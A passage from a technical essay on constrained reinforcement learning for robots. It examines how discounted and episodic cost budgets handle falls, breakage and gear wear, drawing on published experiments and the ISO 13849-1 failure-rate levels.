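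| 1 (no discount) | 1 | 0.01 |

You could not check the budget in the first row with any realistic training run, because one violation at the first step in every 2.3 million episodes would use it up.

Paternain and colleagues derive the same threshold for robots that operate indefinitely, but their guarantee covers only the period up to the chosen step T. Their theorem also requires that a safe enough policy exists, which with these numbers means one whose chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most about four in a billion.

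Mestres and colleagues take a milder approach. They let the robot violate the constraint on an average share δ/(T + 1) of steps and apply the same discount weights to both sides of the inequality. Without discounting, this guarantees that the chance of a violation is at most δ. With a discount factor of 0.999 and T = 1,000, a 1% target becomes a guarantee of 1.7%, which many designers could accept. With a factor of 0.99, the bound is about 2,300 times the target and guarantees nothing. They mention that a smaller allowance would restore the exact guarantee, but they kept a discount factor below 1 because it worked better in their experiments.

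Only a budget of zero still rules out every violation, because every weight γ^t is positive. *SB-TRPO* (2025) bases its method on this and argues that a positive threshold confuses the safety requirement with a tuning parameter. The guarantee applies only to a policy that meets the zero limit exactly, and this is hard to check from a finite batch of episodes. With γ = 0.99, a policy that falls at step 1,000 in 1% of episodes has an average discounted cost of 0.00000043, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

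### Discounted training, undiscounted reports

Training often reduces a different number from the one that papers report. Tetteh and Fleming note that the implementations they tested train their value functions on discounted costs, while the evaluation sums undiscounted costs over 1,000 steps and compares the total with a budget of 25.

The plain and discounted sums of the same violations can differ greatly. If 25 violations are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, their discounted sum at γ = 0.99 is about 2.5. If all 25 come at the start, it is 22.2, and if all come at the end, it is 0.0012. The plain sum is 25 in all three cases. Using 25 as the discounted limit would permit about 250 evenly spread violations per episode. Lowering the limit to 2.5 fixes this only if violations are spread evenly, because that limit also permits 633 consecutive violations at the end of an otherwise clean episode.

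The gap between discounted and undiscounted cost is smaller for short episodes. In the 50-step Circle2D task, a discount factor γ of 0.99 removes only about a fifth of the total if costs are spread evenly over the episode. The size of the gap depends on the episode's length relative to 1/(1 − γ).

OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses both the plain and the discounted sum of costs. Its code records the total plain cost of each episode. Its version of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard Lagrangian method, uses the mean of these totals to raise or lower the penalty λ. The policy learns from cost advantages, calculated with a cost critic, the network that predicts future cost. Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to a second library, describes the same arrangement, with a discount factor of 0.99 and an undiscounted episode cost of 50 as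 its example.

So λ depends on the total cost that papers report, and the penalty rises when a policy has many late violations. This is better than one would expect from the discounted formula. The policy update also discounts costs from each time step, not from the start of the episode. A fall at step 460 has a weight of 0.95 for the action taken five steps earlier, so the robot can learn to avoid a stumble just before the fall.

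For the first action of the episode, the same fall has a weight of 0.0098. If the fall is really caused by a gait that starts heating the motor in the first second, that gait gets very little of the penalty for the fall during training. Making λ about 100 times as large could compensate, but it would also make the penalty for immediate violations about 100 times as large.

OmniSafe includes an episode's total cost in the average that sets λ only if the episode terminates or reaches its time limit. When the end of a training batch cuts an episode short, its steps still train the policy, but its cost doesn't count towards the average. Long episodes are more likely to be cut off than short ones, so in tasks where robots can fall, the average may overrepresent episodes that ended early.

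Removing the discount from training would close the gap, but it makes learning harder. *SaFormer* (2023) compares methods that learn from recorded data. It tests them on simulated running tasks, with a limit of 400 on the discounted cost in one test and 4,300 on the undiscounted cost in another. All the comparison methods broke the undiscounted limit. Two of them, which learn a value for every action, became extremely unstable with a cost discount factor of 1 (no discounting). The paper's own method, which treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence, still performed well.

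### When an episode ends early

An episode's total cost can also be lower because the episode is shorter. Suppose a walking robot incurs a cost of 0.05 per time step for running its motors slightly above their rated load, and no cost for falling. Walking for the full 1,000 steps costs 50, twice a budget of 25, but falling at step 400 ends the episode at a cost of 20. A robot that falls at that point in every episode therefore counts as safe under this budget, while one that stays up does not.

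An optimal policy might not fall every time, because that would leave some of the budget unused. If it falls at step 400 in five episodes out of six and completes the sixth, its mean cost is exactly 25. A robot that can reduce the load on its motors by walking more gently has a better option, and training may find it. But if the robot carries a pack so heavy that even standing overloads the motors, it can meet the budget only by ending episodes early.

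The learning algorithm can push the robot towards falling over. OmniSafe adds the cost critic's estimate of the costs that would have followed when an episode reaches its time limit, but adds zero when an episode terminates. With γ = 0.99, an overloaded robot that incurs a cost of 0.05 per step has about 5 units of discounted cost ahead of it if it keeps walking, and a fall removes all of it by terminating the episode. If walking earns a reward of 1 per step, each further step has a penalised reward of 1 − 0.05λ. Once λ exceeds 20, this is negative and falling over is the better choice. λ keeps rising for as long as the average cost stays above the limit.

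Eckel and colleagues saw signs of this distortion in a simulated one-legged hopper task, their only task in which episodes could end early. During the first third of training, TRPO-Lag had lower episode costs than SAC-LB, which uses a barrier function in place of λ, but its episodes were also much shorter. TRPO-Lag's EMCC, which is divided by episode length, was 0.85, higher than SAC-LB's 0.76.

They conclude that TRPO-Lag explored less safely at that stage. The evidence is thin because each method had three training runs and TRPO-Lag again had larger batches. Over the whole of training, TRPO-Lag committed violations on 17% of steps and SAC-LB on 73%, which already accounts for episode length. The hopper results do show that a low episode cost means little unless the episode length is also reported.

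A designer can remove the incentive to fall by assigning a cost to the fall itself. In the overload example, a fall at step 400 avoids 30 units of cost, so the fall would have to cost at least 30 to cancel the saving. A fall in the first second would have to cost nearly 50. A separate budget for falls avoids this calculation. Safety Gym avoids the problem by running every episode to its full length, which is easy in simulation, but a physical robot lying on its side cannot continue the task.

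### After the budget is gone

The constraint limits the expected total cost, calculated at the start of the episode. It does not specify what the robot should do at step 300 if it has already committed 25 violations. Suppose a memoryless policy has an independent 2.5% chance of a violation at each of 1,000 steps, so its mean cost is 25. If it commits 25 violations in the first 300 steps, it carries on as before and adds another 17.5 on average. About 45% of its episodes end with more than 25 violations because, like the memoryless policy in the two-action task, it does not track how many it has already committed.

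Discounting makes the remaining budget behave oddly. Ho and colleagues, whose method applies the limit again at every decision, show that the allowance for future costs, measured from the present step, is

$$d_t=\frac{d-\text{discounted cost so far}}{\gamma^{t}}$$

With γ = 0.99, a budget of 1 and no violations so far, this allowance grows to 2.7 after 100 steps and to about 102 after 460 steps (nine seconds). The discounted sum of a 0-or-1 cost can never exceed 100, so from then on even a rule that checks the budget at every step no longer restricts the robot.

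The limit can also be too strict partway through an episode. In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) analyse an example from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* in which an optimal plan stops being optimal as it is carried out. The example limits the long-run share of time spent in bad states, but the same reasoning applies to summed costs.

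Suppose half of a robot's runs lead to rough ground, where it commits violations on 20% of steps whatever it does. The other half lead to level ground, where it can choose a slow gait that earns a reward of 10 per step or a fast gait that earns 20 but causes violations on 10% of steps. Violations may occur on at most 12.5% of steps, averaged over all runs. The fast gait's 10% is below this limit, but using it would bring the overall average to (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%. The robot must therefore walk slowly on level ground because of violations on rough ground, which it knows it will not reach in that run.

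Chong and colleagues show that the slow gait is optimal for a changed problem, in which the limit on level ground is 5% because the rough ground has used up the rest. They then give an example where the limit rises instead. A person wants to be penniless no more than 30% of the time, and in an ordinary life with sensible spending is penniless 20% of the time. If the person wins the lottery, an unlikely event with probability ε, the limit on time spent penniless becomes 20% + 10%/ε. When ε is 1%, the limit is 1,020%, so the winner may squander everything. The quadruped whose violations all occur on slopes meets its budget in the same way.

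Haviv's remedy was to apply the limit to every run, which would stop the lottery winner from squandering everything. In Haviv's own example, however, this leaves no permissible policy, because runs on rough ground break a 12.5% limit whatever the robot does. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only the consequences of decisions, which here means applying the limit only on level ground. The robot could then use the fast gait, and its average over all runs would be 15%, above the designer's original limit.

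## Falls and breakage when the robot cannot be replaced

An expected cost budget averages cost over episodes that all begin with a working robot. A simulator provides one every time, but if a physical robot breaks and cannot be replaced, the later damage-free episodes that should have offset the break never happen.

### How a small risk adds up

Suppose a walking robot has a 1% chance of falling in each episode, independently of the others, which exactly meets a budget of 0.01 falls per episode. Its chance of getting through 100 episodes without a fall is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each episode lasts 20 seconds, the robot walks 180 episodes an hour and falls 1.8 times on average.

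Suppose also that one fall in 50 breaks the robot. The chance of a break is then 0.01/50 = 0.0002 per episode, and over n episodes it is

$$\Pr(\text{break within }n\text{ episodes})=1-(1-0.0002)^n$$

| Episodes | Time spent walking | Chance of no fall | Chance of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 minutes | 37% | 2% |
| 500 | 2.8 hours | 0.7% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 0.004% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 28 hours | practically zero | 63% |
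| 20,000 | 111 hours | practically zero | 98% |

The policy meets the budget in every row, because the constraint does not depend on how many episodes the robot has to survive. To keep the chance of a break within 5,000 episodes to 1%, the designer would need a budget of about 0.0001 falls per episode, a hundredth of the original.

A real robot's falls are rarely independent. If most of them happen on wet floors, a robot at a dry site may never fall, and one at a wet site will probably break much sooner than the table suggests.

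Breakage can even lower the recorded average number of falls per episode. Suppose a laboratory schedules 10,000 episodes and counts those the robot misses after breaking as episodes without falls. On average, the robot completes about 4,300 episodes and falls 43 times, which is 0.0043 falls per scheduled episode, less than half the budget. Similarly, the overloaded robot lowered its cost within a single episode by falling over.

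### One robot and a hundred robots

Suppose a company runs 100 of these robots for 5,000 episodes each and repairs every break immediately. It should expect about 100 breaks, with a standard deviation of 10, so the total will nearly always be between 80 and 120. If the company stocks parts for 120 repairs, it can be fairly confident that they will last.

A laboratory with one robot expects one break over the same 5,000 episodes. This is the same average per robot as the company's, but only the company can plan around it. If the laboratory can repair the robot each time, it has a 37% chance of no breaks, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. If it can't, the project has a 63% chance of ending early.

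Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe this gap using ergodicity, a concept from probability theory. A reward process is ergodic if the average reward over many robots at one time step equals the average over one robot's endless run. In their example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

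It would be easy to conclude that the fault lies in taking an expected value at all. But consider the expected total over n trips, counting zero for every trip after the robot's destruction:

$$\text{direct route: } 8{,}910\,(1-0.99^n)\qquad\qquad \text{safe route: } 80\,n$$

The direct route is ahead for the first 22 trips and behind from the 23rd onwards. If the deadline is measured in time steps, the direct robot makes twice as many trips and stays ahead until about its 190th. The expected value over the robot's working life therefore favours the safe route if that life is long enough. The average over a single trip is misleading because it is calculated as if the robot were intact at the start of every trip.

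The direct route is not ergodic under the strict definition, which compares the average across robots with one robot's long-run average at every time step. Robots average 89 points on their first trip, while any one robot's long-run average is zero. Baumann and colleagues also give a weaker definition that compares only late time steps. The direct route satisfies that one because both averages are zero once every robot is wrecked. An expected cost budget for episodes that start with an intact robot corresponds to the first-trip average.

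A designer could treat the robot's whole working life as one episode and limit expected breaks to 0.01 per life. Because a robot that cannot be repaired can break only once, this would limit the probability of losing it to 1%. But each episode would then use up a robot's entire life, and only a simulator can supply thousands of such episodes.

### Staying able to return

A fall matters less if the robot can get back to a state from which it can carry on. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) based their definition of safety on this idea in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They objected, as Wachi and colleagues did later, to the assumption that a robot can get from any state to any other. A robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash, and an algorithm that relies on this assumption would break most physical systems before it had explored much.

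They did not demand a certain return, because there is typically some tiny chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks the machine. Instead, they imagine that someone recalls the robot at a random time T, and they ask for a return policy π_r that brings it home with at least a chosen probability δ:

$$\Pr\big(\pi_r \text{ reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T\big)\;\ge\;\delta$$

Here s_0 is the home state and S_T is the robot's state at the recall. δ is now a probability of success, whereas in the chance constraints above it was a probability of failure. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe states and actions cannot replace this condition, because safety depends on how often a robot visits a risky state as well as on which states it visits, as the table of breaks shows.

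Deciding whether any policy satisfies the condition is NP-hard, so their algorithm enforces a stricter one that it can compute efficiently. It first finds the best policy for returning home, then explores under a limit on an expected sum. This is again a constrained Markov decision process, but here the limit controls the robot's chance of getting home.

That chance applies to one outing. With δ = 0.99, a helicopter has a 37% chance of returning from all 100 outings if each starts afresh, the same as the walking robot. Raising that chance to 99% would require a δ of about 0.9999. The condition limits the right risk for each outing, but whoever sets δ still has to account for the robot's whole service life.

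A robot needs to keep a safe way back as well as avoid dangerous ground. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compared several ways for a simulated rover to explore terrain with a crater. A rover that avoided unsafe ground but ignored the way back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. One that also considered the way back explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

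A robot's chance of getting up after a fall may depend on where it lands. *ROOF* (2026) tested a policy for getting up from under obstacles, using the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. The robot stood up in every attempt on open, flat ground but in only 95 of 150 attempts under obstacles. It could push a board or a box aside and could roll out from under a table, but it usually failed when a ladder beneath a board caught one of its limbs.

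### What falls have cost real robots

For small robots, the main price of a fall was once time. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot of about 7 kg, directly on hardware. Each reset after a fall took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole episode, and repeated falls could damage the motors. They therefore limited the tilt of the robot's body to 15 degrees of pitch (forwards or backwards) and 30 degrees of roll (sideways), using the function

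$$f=\min\big(15^\circ-|\text{pitch}|,\;30^\circ-|\text{roll}|\big)$$

The function f is positive while the robot is within both limits and negative when it exceeds either. Ha and colleagues wrote a constraint that requires the average of f across episodes to be at least zero at every time step. Their algorithm optimises a looser version that adds f over all the steps and gives the sum a single penalty weight λ, so a good step can make up for a bad one at another time.

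Unlike the costs in earlier sections, f lets good behaviour offset bad. If a robot pitches to 60 degrees, f is −45 degrees, and three steps of standing perfectly upright, at +15 degrees each, cancel it. A budget on non-negative costs at least prevents a robot from offsetting a tip-over by standing upright.

The system nevertheless worked well. In two of three runs on flat ground, Minitaur learned to walk forwards and backwards in about an hour and a half without human help. The third run needed two manual resets, whereas an earlier system had needed hundreds. In Ha and colleagues' simulations, the robot fell about 40 times during training with the constraint and over 100 times with the same algorithm without it. A fixed penalty of exactly the right size led to fewer falls than the constraint, but finding that size takes trial runs in which the robot also falls. At 12 seconds each, 40 falls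 take eight minutes, which is tolerable if none of them breaks anything.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, used a different safeguard. When the robot comes close to falling, a separate recovery policy takes control and keeps it until a simple model of the robot's dynamics predicts that the learning policy can safely resume. They report these falls during training:

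| Task | Setting | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Walking with feet close together | Simulated Laikago, 24 kg | 2.46% of episodes |
| Balancing on two legs | Simulated Laikago, 24 kg | 7.19% of episodes |
| Pacing | Simulated Laikago, 24 kg | 9.50% of episodes |
| Energy-saving gait | Real A1, 12.7 kg | None in 45 minutes |
| Walking with feet close together | Real A1, 12.7 kg | None in 29 minutes |
| Balancing on two legs | Real A1, 12.7 kg | Fewer than 5 in 28 minutes |

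The lowest simulated rate is 335 falls in 13,600 episodes. If one fall in 50 broke the robot, that would mean about seven broken robots. The real results look much better, but they come from a lighter robot with a different recovery controller and far less training. A robot that falls 1.8 times an hour would still have an 11% chance of completing the 74 minutes recorded without a fall. Even the 177 hardware trials without a fall in *Sample, Simulate, Select* (2026) support only a success rate of at least 98%.

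Recent humanoid tests differ widely in how much a fall matters. In *ReLoco* (2026), experimenters disturbed a real humanoid 68 times while it stood, walked or ran. It stayed on its feet 21 times and fell and recovered 38 times. The other nine attempts triggered its hardware protection, which ended the trial. In separately timed recoveries, getting up took two to three seconds on average, so most of these falls did little more than interrupt the robot briefly.

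*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for a 42 kg humanoid. Without padding, the robot typically failed catastrophically within its first three falls. Housings cracked, actuators jammed, and circuit boards needed repair before testing could continue. If the robot broke once every three falls, a budget of 0.01 falls per episode would give it an average life of 300 episodes, or an hour and 40 minutes of walking.

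Wang and colleagues then covered the robot with a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. It went through more than 30 falls without visible damage or loss of function, and the median impact pressure on its surface dropped from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals. The padding clearly lowered the risk of breakage, though a robot that breaks in one fall out of 50 would also survive 30 falls 55% of the time. The policy's fall rate alone doesn't predict well how long a robot will last, because the same rate could destroy the bare robot within hours and leave the padded one working for weeks.

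In their tests of single joints, bare joints consistently failed after around 20 drops from a height of one metre, so the earlier drops had presumably weakened them. A calculation that treats falls as independent, each with the same chance of breakage, ignores this hidden damage.

Falls also differ widely in force. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated over 5,000 falls of a Unitree G1. When the walking controller kept running until impact, the peak contact force averaged 4,036 newtons, with a standard deviation of 2,542. A policy trained to fall safely, by turning the body and bracing with the arms, reduced the average by 68%, to 1,279 newtons.

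On the real robot, Meng and colleagues measured impulse (force accumulated over time) instead of peak force. The trained policy had a peak impulse of 286 newton-seconds, 22% lower than the 367 measured when the robot's joints went slack and resisted motion. This improvement is useful but does not confirm the 68% reduction, which refers to a different quantity and a less sensible alternative. A budget that counts each fall as 1 would not reflect either reduction.

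### When expected damage is the right limit

Expected cost can be the right thing to limit for an owner of many robots. Suppose a break costs $5,000 to repair, including lost working time. At 0.0002 breaks per episode, breaks cost an average of $1 per episode. If a faster gait doubles the rate of breaks but brings in another $2 per episode, the owner gains $1 per episode on average.

Over the hundred-robot company's 500,000 episodes, that is a gain of $500,000. The repair bill for the faster gait would have a standard deviation of only about $70,000. An owner who insisted that no robot may ever break would give up this gain to avoid damage that money could fix.

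An owner who knows all the prices may not need a budget, because the learning algorithm can subtract repair costs from the reward. A budget becomes useful when something other than money is scarce, such as spare legs or technicians' time. Both arguments assume that breaks are largely independent. A hundred robots with the same policy may all slip on ice one morning, or all receive the same fault in a software update. The yearly average might look normal even if the company ran out of spares in one day.

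Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, put a limit of this kind on a PR2, a research robot with two arms. Their aim was to keep expected damage below a threshold D_safe throughout training as well as at the end. They assume that damage can occur only when the robot breaks a stated safety rule, which gives the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}]\;\le\;p_u\,d_{\max}\;\le\;D_{\text{safe}}$$

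where p_u is the rate at which the robot breaks the rule and d_max is the most damage it can do when that happens. They also assume that d_max is proportional to the torque limit of the motors and choose units in which the two are equal. With D_safe = 0.5, as in most of their simulations, a robot that breaks the rule half the time may use 1 newton-metre of torque. It may use the full 3 newton-metres only if it breaks the rule at most a sixth of the time. An untested policy therefore starts out weak, and the limit rises as its record improves.

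Limiting expected damage is better than limiting the number of violations, because it restricts how bad a violation can be as well as how often one occurs. The algorithm from Held and colleagues also allows for the possibility that its next change to the policy or the torque limit will make the robot less safe. When they removed any part of that allowance in simulation, expected damage exceeded the limit.

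The real PR2 had to swirl a full cup of almonds without spilling any. In five repetitions, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds over about eight minutes of operation with the adaptive torque limit, and 18.2 without a limit. Because of friction in the arm, Held and colleagues had to start at 1.8 newton-metres, above the D_safe of 1.3. Starting below D_safe would have guaranteed that even a policy that always breaks the rule stays within the damage limit. The method lost that guarantee, but the calculated damage still remained below the limit.

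Almonds suit a limit on expected damage well because they are cheap, easy to count and easy to replace. But Held and colleagues' constraint limited the product of the violation rate and the torque, rather than the damage to the almonds. They state that measuring the damage at different torques was outside the scope of their work.

### Missing prices and injured people

Nobody seems to have reliable figures for the cost of a fall. Meng and colleagues weight the contact force on each part of the robot by that part's replacement cost and importance. Their weights are 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. In *Robot Crash Course* (2025), from Disney Research, Strauch, Müller and colleagues found that most damage to their two-legged robot occurred at the head, followed by the shoulders and elbows. They chose weights of 4 for the head,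 3 for the shoulders, 2 for the elbows and 1 for the pelvis and legs.

Strauch and colleagues square the weighted force, so a blow to the head counts 16 times as much as the same blow to a leg. For Meng and colleagues, it counts at least 1,000 times as much. Elbows are among the parts that one robot should protect and the other should land on. Both sets of weights may be sensible because the robots and aims differ, but an expected damage budget calculated with one set would mean almost nothing under the other.

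*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) judges damage without using prices, by contact force, the kinetic energy of each body part and how hard the joints hit their end stops. These are reasonable signs of harm and help to compare two ways of falling, but an owner can't tell from them what a fall will cost.

Even the published forces are hard to compare. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) reports peaks above 400 newtons when a G1 collapses without resistance, about a tenth of the average peak in the simulations by Meng and colleagues. Both figures could be right, since they come from different ways of falling and cover different contacts, but a designer would have trouble knowing how to estimate the cost of damage from them.

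A humanoid robot costs several hundred thousand dollars, according to a developer cited by The Robot Report. A laboratory that breaks its only prototype loses that money, the months until a replacement is ready, and perhaps the project. It could assign a very high cost to a break, but the right figure would depend on how many episodes the robot still has to complete.

Injury to people is the clearest case against offsetting. Someone hit by a falling robot gains nothing from the thousands of episodes in which it hit nobody. Padding can greatly reduce the pressure of the impact, but a heavy robot can still land on someone. When Wang and colleagues pushed their 42 kg humanoid over onto a pressure-sensitive film, padding lowered the highest pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals.

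### Dangerous failures per hour

Safety engineers for industrial machines also accept a failure rate above zero. The standard ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a control system that protect people, such as the circuit that stops a robot arm when someone opens its cage. It has five performance levels, from a (the least demanding) to e. The levels depend on PFH. *Änderung der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), defines PFH as the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour.

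PFH is therefore also an expected rate, so an objection to a budget of 0.01 falls per episode has to consider its size, not just that it is an average above zero. According to IDEC, a supplier of industrial controls, level a corresponds to between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in 10,000. The walking robot's 1.8 falls an hour is 18,000 times the highest rate in that range. To match that rate, the robot could fall only once in 1.8 million episodes.

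The comparison gives a sense of scale, but a fall and a dangerous failure are different events. A dangerous failure is a fault that leaves a protective function unable to do its job, such as a relay that sticks and no longer cuts the power. It hurts nobody unless someone needs the protection while the fault is present. A robot can fall because its policy misjudged a slope, even when every component is working, so a robot whose stop circuit meets level e could still fall as often as once a minute.

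Engineers measure a fall rate by counting falls, but they calculate PFH by analysing the control system. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report, sets out such calculations for systems with one or two channels, with and without automatic fault detection. Cutting the power is the usual way to make a machine safe, but it can cause a walking robot to fall.

David Brandt's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* (Automation World, 2026) treats fall prevention as a protective function in its own right. Brandt argues that people will often be near humanoid robots, that a robot weighing over 30 kg can injure someone, and that nobody can dodge a robot that falls on them from behind. By this argument, the function needs at least level c in controlled surroundings, with protective footwear and without children or stairs, and level e where injuries could be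 severe.

Brandt is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which makes competing robot arms, and the article argues against humanoids in general. But the article's safety levels agree with the risk graph in *ISO 13849-1:2023*, a summary of the standard. If people are frequently exposed to a hazard and can hardly avoid it, the graph requires level c for reversible injuries and level e for irreversible ones. ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must balance to stay upright, was still a working draft when Brandt wrote.

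Even with fall prevention as the protective function, a low PFH would cover only falls caused by component failures. Falls caused by the policy's learned behavior would need separate evidence, and these may well be the majority for a robot trained by reinforcement learning. The standard does, however, tie the tolerated rate per hour of operation to how badly someone could get hurt. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer chooses d and the episode length freely, and nothing in the model links either of them to injury severity.

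## Wear, where costs do add up

An expected cost budget protects poorly against breakage from a single fall. It suits wear better, because wear builds up gradually and engineers already measure it with a running total.

### Miner's rule

Engineers estimate metal fatigue with Miner's rule, which Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, apply to tools held by a robot arm. Laboratory tests show how many cycles N a material survives at a given stress. The rule assumes that each cycle at that stress uses up 1/N of the part's life. If a part goes through n_k cycles at stress level k, and would survive N_k of them, the share of its life used so far is

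$$D=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N_k}$$

and the rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. Suppose a gear survives 1,000,000 light cycles or 10,000 heavy ones. After 500,000 light cycles and 2,000 heavy ones, it has used 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 of its life.

This is a cumulative cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process. If c_t is the share of life used at time step t, the episode cost is the wear from that episode. The weights come from material tests, so the designer does not have to guess how many mild loads equal a severe one. On the curve for aluminium gears in Meijdam (2013), *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, doubling the stress divides the number of cycles to failure by about 14. A cost of 1 for every step with "high" torque would miss such large differences in wear.

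Offsetting is also legitimate here, because a gentle episode really does leave more of the gear's life for a rough one.

Wear doesn't justify discounting costs, because a load late in an episode ages a gear tooth as much as the same load at the start. It also doesn't justify renewing the budget each episode. A robot that always uses its full budget of 0.0001 of a gear's life per episode will have worn out two gears after 20,000 episodes, and its budget will still be the same. The designer has to work out the intended number of episodes separately and account for it when setting d.

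### Five minutes of learning

LEO, a two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology, was designed to learn to walk by trial and error on its own motors. *Reinforcement Learning on autonomous humanoid robots* (Schuitema, 2012) reports that its hip gearboxes typically broke after five to ten minutes of learning. Softer couplings between motor and leg extended that to about half an hour. In simulation, LEO fell at least 5,000 times and needed about three hours to learn to walk on a perfectly flat floor, or about six with a realistic floor and control delay.

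Meijdam puts the average life of LEO's gearbox at five minutes when the robot learns from scratch and half an hour when it improves an existing gait. With a hand-programmed controller, LEO could walk for more than eight hours without a failure.

Meijdam examined a suspected cause of gear failure, the small gap between gear teeth known as backlash. When a motor reverses its torque, the teeth separate, cross the gap and strike each other on the other side. LEO's learning algorithm chose new voltages 30 times a second, at first more or less at random, so reversals were frequent. Meijdam treated each reversal as a load cycle and used Miner's rule to predict when the last gear would fail.

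Meijdam tested the prediction on a bench by attaching one of LEO's motors to a pendulum with about the same inertia as LEO's leg and driving it with random voltages. The predicted gearbox life was 298 seconds, but three gearboxes lasted 11,220, 11,940 and 13,380 seconds, about 40 times as long. Meijdam then limited each change of voltage to a third of the maximum, and two gearboxes had not failed when the tests stopped after 17 hours.

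The rule therefore correctly predicted which signal was gentler on the gears, but it was badly wrong about how long a gear would last. Meijdam concluded that random motions contribute little to the five-minute failures and suggested that footsteps and falls may cause more of the damage. A wear budget that counts only torque reversals could miss most of the wear.

### Gears against falls

Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, used the same approach to compare nine ways for LEO to explore. They worked in simulation because experiments on the real robot would have kept damaging it. Their measure of gear fatigue is

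$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{45\,N_k}$$

where K is the number of torque reversals and N_k is the number of cycles the gear would survive at the torque of reversal k. The gear has 45 teeth, and the formula assumes that they share the load equally. The formula predicts a failure when J reaches 1, so a J of 50 means roughly 50 worn-out gears. Falls do not enter J, and Koryakovskiy and colleagues counted them separately. These are the averages over 50 runs:

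| How the robot chooses a voltage | Gear lives used in learning | Falls in learning | Gear life after learning (minutes) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: always the one with the best estimate | 68.7 | 1,984 | 13 | 1,908 |
| ε-greedy: at random 5% of the time | 79.1 | 3,529 | 12 | 2,109 |
| PADA: at most one voltage level from the last choice | 1.9 | 5,099 | 699 | 1,824 |
| PADA-2: at most two levels from the last choice | 4.9 | 2,962 | 166 | 1,930 |
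| OU: greedy, plus slowly drifting noise | 58.3 | 15,919 | 54 | 3,501 |
| ε-PADA: 5% of the time, at random near the last choice | 55.5 | 2,478 | 18 | 2,193 |
| ε-OU: drifting noise 5% of the time | 63.2 | 2,098 | 16 | 2,012 |
| OU-PADA: PADA's limit, plus drifting noise | 2.9 | 12,435 | 1,292 | 2,811 |
| AC-OU: 5% of the time, the last choice plus noise | 49.7 | 2,348 | 21 | 1,951 |

PADA (previous action-dependent action) cut gear fatigue to about a 37th of its level under the greedy method, but the robot fell about two and a half times as often. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. A robot that can change its voltage only slightly at each step rarely reverses its torque, which spares the gears, but a robot that has begun to topple may need a sudden reversal to catch itself. PADA-2, which allows larger changes, had 42% fewer falls than PADA and 2.6 times the fatigue,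 as this explanation predicts.

The comparison with greedy selection exaggerates the conflict somewhat. PADA also picks a random permitted action 5% of the time, so ε-greedy selection is a closer match, and PADA had only 1.4 times as many falls as ε-greedy. In Meijdam's own simulations of LEO, fall rates did not differ significantly between PADA and unrestricted learning, although those simulations used PADA only in the first half of training.

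Time-correlated (drifting) noise caused about eight times as many falls as greedy selection and barely reduced gear fatigue. But the robot explored more and ended with the highest return.

Reducing gear damage can increase falls, and vice versa, so a designer who adds both harms into one cost has to decide how much weight a fall gets relative to a gear. Greedy selection used about 67 more gears than PADA, and PADA caused 3,115 more falls. PADA therefore has the lower total only if a fall is weighted at less than about a 47th of a gear. The right weight depends on the robot. LEO's aluminium gears are easy to damage, and Koryakovskiy and colleagues note that hardened steel would withstand reversals much better.

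Separate budgets for gears and falls avoid the exchange. With limits of 5 gears and 3,000 falls for the whole of training, only PADA-2 qualifies. If the designer lowers the fall limit to 2,500, none of the nine methods qualifies. That is useful to know before training on hardware, and a single combined budget could hide it.

### A budget for a gear's whole life

Suppose a gear has to last for n = 10,000 episodes. The designer divides its life equally among them, which gives an undiscounted expected budget of a = 1/n = 0.0001 of its life per episode. This fixes the average total wear at 1, but the owner of one robot needs to know how far that robot's total could stray from the average.

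That depends on the most wear a single episode can cause. Call this m, again as a share of the gear's life. A quantity that lies between 0 and m and averages a has a variance of at most a(m − a). If episodes are independent, their variances add, so the total wear W has

$$\text{SD}(W)\;\le\;\sqrt{n\,a\,(m-a)}\;=\;\sqrt{m-a}$$

where SD is the standard deviation and the last step uses na = 1. For the same average wear, this gives:

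| Most wear in one episode (share of gear life) | Largest standard deviation of total wear |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 (twice the average) | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 1 (the whole gear) | 100% |

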